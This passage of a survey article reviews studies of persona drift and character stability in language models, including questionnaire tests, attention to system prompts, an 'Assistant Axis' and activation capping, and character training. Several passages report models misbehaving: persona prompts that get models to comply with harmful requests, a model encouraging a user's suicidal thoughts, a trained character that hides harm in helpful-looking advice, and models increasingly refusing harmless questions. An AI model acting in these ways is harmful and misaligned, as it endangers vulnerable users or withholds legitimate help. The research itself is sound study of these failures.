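| GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In all three open families, the smallest model has the most unchanged scores. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, and that size matters more than model family. The totals support the first claim better than the second. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B are almost the same size, but their totals differ by ten. The totals for the two Qwen models differ by only four, even though one model is ten times the size of the other.

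The Llama results also don't show a steady trend. The total falls from 23 to 6 between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then stays about the same up to 405 billion. If size itself caused drift, we would expect the total to fall somewhat further in a model nearly six times larger.

### What changed in the larger models

The number of unchanged personality scores is the same in the small and medium models of each family: 4 for Llama, 7 for Mixtral and 11 for Qwen. Nearly all of the decline in the totals comes from the group on relationships and interests, which accounts for 15 of the 17 points that Llama loses and 7 of the 8 that Mixtral loses.

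Six of the 17 scores in that group come from a friendship questionnaire about the other participant. The 36 themes come from a psychology experiment designed to make people feel closer. If a model rates its partner as a better friend after 36 intimate questions, it may be responding as a person would, and we wouldn't normally call that a loss of identity in a person.

The small models may have been stable because they often refused to take part. A model that keeps saying it has no friends or regrets adds little to the conversation that could alter its later answers. Choi and colleagues used a program to group the replies by topic, and two of the small models' ten main topics consisted of statements about being an AI. Neither larger group had such a topic. The large model instead talked about itself, inventing experiences and feelings. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small models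 mostly explained concepts as an AI instead of joining in the conversation.

The test for change has its own weakness, because a result that isn't significant may simply be noisy. In a simple test of whether a score has changed between two points, the statistic is

t = √n × (average change) / (standard deviation of the change),

where n is the number of conversations. With 20 conversations, a change is significant if t is above about 2.1 in either direction. Suppose one model's score rises by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t is about 4.5, and the score counts as changed. Another model's score rises by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a t of only 1.5. The second model moved five times as far but counts as stable. Choi and colleagues used related tests with the same property. If larger models give less variable answers, as Tosato and colleagues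 found, these tests will detect smaller changes in them.

Choi and colleagues then gave personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the models that had drifted most. Half of the personas were outgoing and goal-oriented, and the other half were emotionally sensitive and easily influenced by others. Llama's number of unchanged scores rose from 7 without a persona to 16 with the outgoing personas and 10 with the sensitive ones. GPT-4o's fell from 5 to 2 with the outgoing personas and rose to 6 with the sensitive ones. The article's text swaps Llama's 16 and 10 in one place, but its table and a later passage match the order given here.

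A persona may therefore have helped Llama, though the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Each kind of persona had only ten conversations, half as many as before. With fewer conversations, the same amount of drift is less likely to be statistically significant, so more scores would count as unchanged even if the persona had no effect.

### The same questions in a different order

Tosato and colleagues used a framework called PERSIST to test 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, and collected more than two million ratings. They gave each model the Big Five Inventory and a 27-statement test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The models answered one statement at a time, with their earlier answers still in the context, and repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders. The software always chose the most probable answer, so any variation came from the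 order.

Larger models gave less variable answers to the same question (p < 0.001), but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation was above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That is modest for one question, but a model used as a therapist or tutor should not describe itself differently because of the order of a list.

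Some of the improvement with size may come from the scale itself. Larger models gave more socially desirable answers, with higher scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower ones for neuroticism. Answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, a question with an average rating of m can have a standard deviation of at most

√((5 − m)(m − 1)).

On a 1-to-5 scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when the average is 3, but only about 0.6 when the average is 4.9. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling effect might explain part of the apparent stability.

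The researchers also tested the effect of rewording, using another model to help write 100 versions of each statement. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording produced more variation than reordering did, but in the 19 smaller models the difference was not significant. Larger models may respond more to the small differences in meaning between wordings, in which case some of this variation is a sensible response to a slightly different question.

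Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made the 19 smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the change in variability was −0.51. Both group results have p-values below 0.001. A test on only four models could not give such a low value, so the test on the larger models must have counted individual questions as its data. That makes it strong evidence about those four models but weaker evidence about large models in general.

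Reasoning made the answers less consistent. Answers varied more as reasoning effort increased in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, and more with reasoning than without in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. Yet the models generally became more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification on each run, which leads it to a different rating. They sampled tokens partly at random in this experiment because reasoning models perform poorly otherwise, and a long chain of reasoning gives that randomness more chances to change the answer.

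Larger models are steadier mainly when they play the ordinary assistant character. In *Personality at Scale* (2024), a smaller study that preceded PERSIST, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues also gave models clinical personas. The assistant became steadier as models grew, but with a depression persona, the variability of the neuroticism score fell with size and then rose again. With a schizophrenia persona, that variability jumped at around 32 billion parameters. A developer who wants a model to play a difficult character therefore can't assume that the largest model will be the steadiest.

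### One persona, several tasks

Developers who assign a persona usually care more about whether it stays consistent across users' interactions than about how it answers questionnaires. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political views. The models then completed surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions such as "What music do you like to listen to?", with and without a follow-up. GPT-4o judged which traits the open-ended responses showed, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators on 100 examples.

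The researchers measured inconsistency by entropy,

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log k,

where P(x) is the share of responses that express trait x and k is the number of possible traits. If a model with a happy persona comes across as happy in every response, H is 0. If it comes across as happy in nine responses out of ten and sad in the other, H is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. The table shows the scores for the kind of trait that the persona specified.

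| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Political views | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Among the three Llama models, consistency improves from 3 to 8 billion parameters and then hardly changes. The models come from different releases, so training may account for some of the improvement. Ministral 8B is about as inconsistent as the 3B Llama model, which suggests that model family matters as much as size in this range.

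Entropy doesn't measure whether a model expresses the persona it was assigned. A model told to be antagonistic would also score 0 if it were agreeable every time. Reusens and colleagues therefore checked which traits the models expressed, and found that they had trouble playing antagonistic or careless characters. They attribute this to a bias towards socially desirable answers. If larger models have more of this bias, as the PERSIST results suggest, they could become more consistent but less faithful to unpleasant personas.

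Persona consistency also depended on the task, and was highest in surveys, essays and social media posts. In the question-and-answer tasks, assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than unassigned traits, partly because a question about music, for example, gives a model little opportunity to express political views. A follow-up question slightly improved consistency, but a conversation with only one follow-up is too short to test for drift.

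### After a long coding session

Newer models allow more comparisons between sizes. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a recording of a real programming session between a user and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They copied the context at 12 points in the session and asked each model five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They then asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, so any difference in the answers should come from the session's content, not its length.

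Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 means the reply fully fits the usual assistant character. A model that said it had no preferences would score high, while one that named Python as its favourite would score low. Drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the session. The table compares pairs of models from the same developer. The sizes of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models are not public, so their order is assumed from how the companies market them.

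| Developer | Smaller model: filler, session | Drift | Larger model: filler, session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 2.23, 1.40 | 0.83 | Opus 4.1: 0.88, 0.93 | −0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 2.63, 1.98 | 0.65 | GPT-5: 2.37, 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.22, 1.78 | 0.43 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.73, 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 2.75, 2.48 | 0.27 | Mistral Large: 2.20, 1.70 | 0.50 |
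| Cohere | Command R7B: 2.35, 2.50 | −0.15 | Command A: 2.82, 2.35 | 0.47 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Super 49B: 2.63, 2.38 | 0.25 | Nemotron Super 120B: 2.53, 1.70 | 0.83 |

The larger model drifts less in three of the six pairs and more in the other three. This doesn't fit easily with any general rule about size, though the models in each pair also differ in training.

Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability than Opus 4.1. It scored 2.62 after the filler and 2.65 after the session. Opus 4.1 is a misleading example. It already scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it had little of the assistant character left to lose.

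The measured amount of drift also depends on the judge. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions and used judges from five model families, the judges disagreed even on whether the average score had gone up or down. They agreed more about which models drifted more than others. All the models were reading a session that Claude had taken part in, and they might respond differently to their own earlier replies.

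The latest models still differ widely in drift. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a drift of 1.20, more than any model in the original study. GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

A model with a stable character should also make consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred and looking for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The measured share fell sharply with model size, to below 1% in the largest models.

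Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a single ranking could explain the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises as x becomes more attractive. These rankings predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

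Such rankings fit the choices of more recent models well at quite different sizes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that they predicted 94.4% of new choices on average across seven models. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B was 93.6%, close to the others. But a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, and the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

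Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a ranking to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and used a model to write three worse and three better versions of each. For a statement about a recession, the versions might range from a very deep recession to a very mild one. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A set of seven versions passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

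The table gives the percentage of sequences that passed for three versions of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both conditions, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, also higher than the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than the models they learn from, but they did not test this. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

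A model can fail this test by chance, for example by choosing one version in 10 of 20 trials and the next in 9. It can also pass without responding to the differences between versions, by choosing the statement every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58% of its sequences showed a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any model tested. The pass rate therefore partly measures how consistently a model gives the same answer.

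The GPT-5.4 models chose correctly 96–99% of the time when asked directly which of two versions was better. They could tell the versions apart but did not apply the same ranking when comparing them with something else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar problem with numerical answers. Six models put dollar values on items in several ways, and none was consistent across all the tests. Larger models may well contradict themselves less within a fixed list of choices, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still lack values that carry over to new comparisons.

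### How both findings can be true

Suppose a model's score on a personality trait late in a conversation is

score = starting score + shift + noise.

The shift is a lasting effect of the conversation's topic, and the noise is variation from things that should not matter, such as question order. Tosato and colleagues mainly measured the noise, while Choi and colleagues tested whether there was a shift. For example, a small model might have a shift of 0.1 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, while a large one might have a shift of 0.5 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The large model would then be steadier in Tosato and colleagues' study but drift more in Choi and colleagues' study.

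The conversations also differed. In the PERSIST tests, the history contained only questionnaire statements and single-digit answers, so close attention to it would tend to keep a model's answers consistent. In the other study, the history was full of personal stories, many of them invented, and the same attention could pull the model away from its starting character. The subject matter probably contributed too, since Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their Assistant character when discussing code or writing but moved away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

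To test whether size itself increases drift, researchers would need several models of different sizes with the same training data and post-training, and no distillation between them. Every model would get the same persona, with a biography covering all 36 themes, so that missing details wouldn't lead small models to decline to answer or large ones to invent. The researchers would record how the models behave as well as how they describe themselves, and compare each conversation with neutral text of the same length. They would report the change in points, with its margin of error, instead of counting statistically significant results.

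Each model should do this twice, once in its own conversation and once after reading a transcript that is the same for every model. If the larger models drift more in both cases, they are more easily influenced by context. If they drift more only in their own conversations, the cause is what they write. If the difference disappears when every model is given a full biography, the earlier result came from small models declining to answer and large ones making up a past.

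## Testing the conversation: long contexts, invented biographies and users

As a conversation goes on, the developer's opening instruction makes up a smaller share of the context and may lose influence. The model's own earlier replies may also affect the character it presents, or the user may lead it towards a different one. These effects occur together in ordinary use, so to separate them researchers have to change one part of the conversation and hold the rest fixed.

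### Attention to the opening instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To see how well one copy still followed its prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. Across 200 pairs of prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

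Li and colleagues suspected attention. Each of a transformer's many attention heads divides its own total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of s tokens in a context of t tokens would get a share of

π = s/t.

A 200-token prompt would then get 10% of the weight in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. But in the Llama 2 7B attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share fell in steps. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other chatbot's message. They offer a geometric explanation, in which the model's internal representation of its own text stays close to that of the prompt, while text from someone else adds new directions.

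This showed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it fall together, and the two measurements came from models of different sizes. Li and colleagues therefore changed attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share π with πᵏ, where k lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 70B followed its prompt better with this method, though stronger settings lowered its accuracy on the MMLU exam. Split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt in early rounds but worse in later ones.

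The intervention shows that attention affects how well a model follows its prompt. It is weaker evidence that fading attention caused the drift, since adding weight to an instruction might help the model follow it whatever the cause. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that also points to attention decay. It derives the decay by assuming that attention is spread evenly over the context, so the prompt's share must shrink as the context grows. The steps in Llama 2 7B suggest that real attention heads do not spread attention evenly.

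Training matters here too. Llama 2 7B gave a larger share of its attention to the system prompt after training on human feedback than before it, with the same number of parameters, although that share still declined as the conversation went on. Li and colleagues did not compare drift across model sizes.

### Current models and repeated instructions

Models newer than Llama 2 (2023) also stop following their instructions reliably. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations. When they had to obey a single constraint from the first turn onwards, their average accuracy fell by 26% by the last turn. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, so a long context doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start, so the surrounding text probably makes some difference.

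*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms visible in those turns from 0 to 54. In some conditions, the researchers added a message to the student model's context for its next reply only.

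| Added message | First score | Final score | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt, when the score had moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

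On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches in which the model received the full persona prompt again, and fell by 5.2 points over the others, as we would expect if a description works best when it is recent. But a separate model wrote the most effective message, after comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. The message gave two to four sentences on what to correct. This added new information, so renewed attention to the original prompt can't explain the whole improvement.

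The judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already described forgetting the homework has less reason to bring it up again, so some of the decline may not be a loss of character. The main results also average over the four models, so they don't show whether model size made a difference.

### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of long dialogue. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, for 102 rounds. In one kind, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions at each cut, to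 measure the effect of length without generating a new conversation for every question. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context limits.

The models lost their characters in both kinds of dialogue, but much sooner when the user made ordinary requests. In those dialogues, fidelity was significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, whereas in the interviews it became significantly lower only in the last rounds. The gap remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length can't be the only cause. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, give the model little occasion to speak in character, whereas interview questions repeatedly prompt it to restate who it is.

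As the personas faded, the models moved back towards their default behaviour. Their personality scores became closer to those of the same models with no persona, and the number of word patterns distinguishing responses with a persona from those without one fell by 41%.

This return had mixed effects on the models' other work. Playing a character initially made them worse at general tasks. In the interviews, the quality of their answers then rose towards the no-persona level. In the dialogues full of requests, quality rose and later fell, and the models without a persona also got worse in the later rounds. On IFBench, which checks precise constraints such as using four different conjunctions, the models with personas were less accurate overall. Their accuracy fell steadily in the dialogues full of requests but showed no clear trend in the interviews.

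The models refused more harmful requests as the dialogues went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave advice on how to hurt someone at the start but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with staging a massacre for a television show but later declined.

Larger models lost less of their assigned character. The study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion). Luz de Araujo and colleagues ranked the models in three size groups, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top. Each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points. Gemini's rank is an assumption, but the larger models within the open families also tended to lose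 less. Even the largest models still had significant losses. Choi and colleagues found the opposite trend in models without an assigned persona.

### Whether drift levels off

If drift kept growing, every long conversation would eventually fail. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. At each turn, they compared the tested model's probabilities q for the next token with the probabilities p from GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and served as the reference. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

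D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

which adds up over all possible tokens y and equals zero if the two models agree exactly. In one task, a model rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user pressed for a chattier style. In the other, the model played a customer of a shop or an airline. In both, D moved up and down without a lasting rise.

Dongre and colleagues then fitted the change from one turn to the next in the rewriting task:

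Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ.

If b is negative, D tends to fall after high values, and its average change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the stable level was 20.4. The paper interprets the negative slope as a sign of a restoring force that pulls the model back.

The slope is weak evidence for such a force. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. Without reminders, the estimates of b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The data therefore support the claim that divergence had no strong upward trend over eight turns, but not the claim that something would bring a model back after fifty.

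The effect of size differed between the tasks. In the rewriting task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model settled at 14.8, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model. In the customer task, the larger model's average divergence was higher, at 6.9 compared with 5.8. Reminders of the goal cut average divergence in the customer task by 6–12%, but slightly raised the larger model's estimated level in the rewriting task.

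The simulated student, by contrast, was still losing symptoms at turn 28. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that the shop or airline may keep reminding a customer of its goal, while the student's friend never restated the persona. Drift may also level off because the model has already lost the persona. A model that began as HAL 9000 may be stable now only as an ordinary assistant, so a developer who sees drift stop still needs to check which character the model has settled into.

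### When earlier replies become evidence

Choi and colleagues suggested that a model may treat its own inventions, such as the beach holiday with siblings, as evidence of who it is. Researchers can test whether an earlier reply causes a later one by editing the earlier reply and keeping the user's questions the same.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, did this with a personality questionnaire of 120 statements. The models picked the middle option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", only two or three times in the whole test. The researchers then falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen it for every earlier statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then picked it 30–35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

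The false history clearly changed the answers, but a model could get the same result by copying a repeated letter, without drawing any conclusion about its character. A better test would use a history of varied answers that all described, say, an anxious person. If the model then gave anxious answers to new questions, copying a letter could not explain the result.

A model's earlier answers can also make its later ones more consistent. Sandhan and colleagues ran the questionnaire three times while varying one of five things: the randomness setting, the wording of the options, their order, the instructions, or the wording of the statements. The table shows how often all three answers matched, averaged over the five.

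| Model | Each statement asked separately | Earlier answers kept in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.8% | 53.5% |

The history helped the 70B model a great deal and barely affected the largest one, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with size. The 70B model also belongs to a later release, which may explain some of its lead. Tosato and colleagues similarly found that history made their larger models more stable and their smaller ones less stable.

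Keeping the conversation history made the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo more repeatable in most of the tests, but it also shifted their personality scores more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on the earlier replies. When the two GPT models played 32 characters from works such as *Harry Potter*, keeping the history brought their scores slightly closer to people's ratings of those characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error fell from 6.9 to 6.5, compared with 8.2 for random answers. Earlier replies that are in character can help a model stay in character, which may be one reason the Lestat persona lasted longer in an interview than in a conversation about recipes.

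A developer could also remove the model's earlier replies from the context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced them with one-sentence summaries in real conversations, or kept only the latest exchange. The quality of the next reply often stayed the same, even with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36% of the users' messages made sense on their own. Huang and colleagues also found that hallucinations, reasoning errors and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next when the model could see its past replies.

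The study measured the quality of replies, not the stability of a character, so it doesn't show how much drift deleting replies would prevent. Deleting a reply can also create a new inconsistency. If a model invents a story about a beach holiday and that reply is deleted, the model may deny having told the story when the user later asks about it.

To test the invented biography directly, researchers could ask a model about family in three versions of one conversation. In the first, the model has already described the holiday. In the second, it has said that it is an AI with no childhood, and the third omits the exchange. Repeating this with several sizes of one model would show whether larger models rely more on their own inventions. The falsified questionnaires can't show this, because Sandhan and colleagues describe the result for only one Llama model. In Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic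 task, even the largest models without reasoning made more errors after a history of errors, which gives little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

### How the user moves the model

To study the user's influence, Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant character in models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations from the rest, which gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

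Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as bard and ghost were at one end. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the other, and the default Assistant was very close to that end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the Assistant minus the average for the roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

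Moving the activations along the axis changed how the models described themselves. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The context contained no earlier invention, so the change in activations was enough to produce an invented biography.

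Under this push, Qwen was the most likely of the three models to claim to have lived a human life, while Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones. Llama was the most likely to leave the Assistant character, and it took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, therapy and discussions of AI consciousness moved all three models away from the Assistant. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or asked for a particular literary voice led to replies far from the Assistant. Requests for checklists,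 technical explanations and edits kept the model close to it.

The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it moved far from the Assistant. Practical questions brought it back, and it then refused about half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport. A purely self-reinforcing process would not reverse so easily. The evidence isn't decisive, because the simulated users were responding to the model's earlier replies.

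The same pull would explain why models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study drifted from their assigned characters so quickly when given ordinary requests. A request for a recipe draws a model towards the Assistant, which counts as drift if the model was told to play HAL 9000 but as stability if it was given no role.

### Limiting movement along the axis

Across many roles, models that were further from the Assistant in one reply tended to give more harmful answers in the next, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. But distance alone doesn't make a model harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

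Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If the current position h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v and moves the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

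Lu and colleagues tested the cap with prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful replies to 65–89% of these prompts. The cap cut the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the prompts producing harmful replies. They also chose the cap's settings using these same tests, so it may do less well on new ones.

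They then applied the cap and replayed the user messages from the conversation in which Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts. This time, the model identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

A developer can apply the cap only with access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide. The cap also pulls the model towards the default Assistant, so it would probably hinder a developer who wants the model to play a character convincingly, such as a vampire.

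The experiments don't show whether larger models drift less in response to users, because the three models tested come from different families. None of them was trained for reasoning or uses a mixture-of-experts design, and Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements on models with these features.

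## Testing the fine-tuning: trained character and unintended persona shifts

Activation capping holds a model near the character that post-training gave it. A developer can instead change that character with further training, without changing the number of parameters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same questions, mostly about the model itself. The reward was the model's own rating of each answer. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the 60 versions all differed somewhat, with identities ranging from Llama 3 to "the Guardian Angel of China".

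### Training a character on purpose

According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic has confirmed that it trained Claude on a document describing who Claude should be. Companies don't publish their full methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in helpful-looking advice.

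Each character starts as about ten handwritten first-person statements. GLM 4.5 Air answers a set of questions with these statements in its context, and the model being trained answers the same questions without them. Training then makes the model more likely to give GLM 4.5 Air's answers and less likely to give its own. In a second stage, the model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, all in character, and trains on them.

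To measure the result without a questionnaire, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and another model judged which it had chosen. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training in the loving character, so the same training gave similar characters to models from three different families.

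Maiya and colleagues then told the models to drop any role-play and respond naturally. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering, which adds a trait's direction to the model's activations as it writes, held up better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character best on average. Staying in character isn't always desirable, since a user who asks a sarcastic assistant to stop joking may have a good reason.

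Another test came closer to measuring drift. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual assistant voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. A program then tried to identify the trained character from that second reply, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose from 0.79 after the first stage of training to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The second stage therefore made the models less influenced by an earlier out-of-character reply, at least for one follow-up.

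The training also affected truthfulness. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing (puts humanity's good first) | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the misaligned character, whose statements encourage misleading advice. But Qwen also lost about seven points with each of the two well-meaning characters, several times the standard error of 1.2. With the misaligned character, Qwen's accuracy on the MMLU exam hardly changed (74.1% to 73.5%), while its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points. Changing a model's character can evidently make it less truthful even if it loses little knowledge.

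### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also reward a model directly for staying in character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, using models that play a patient, a student or a casual conversation partner. A simulated patient with depression often seemed "cured" after a few turns.

They measured consistency in three ways, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge J, which gives 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona description P and replies r₁ … r_T, the first two measures are:

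consistency with the prompt = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

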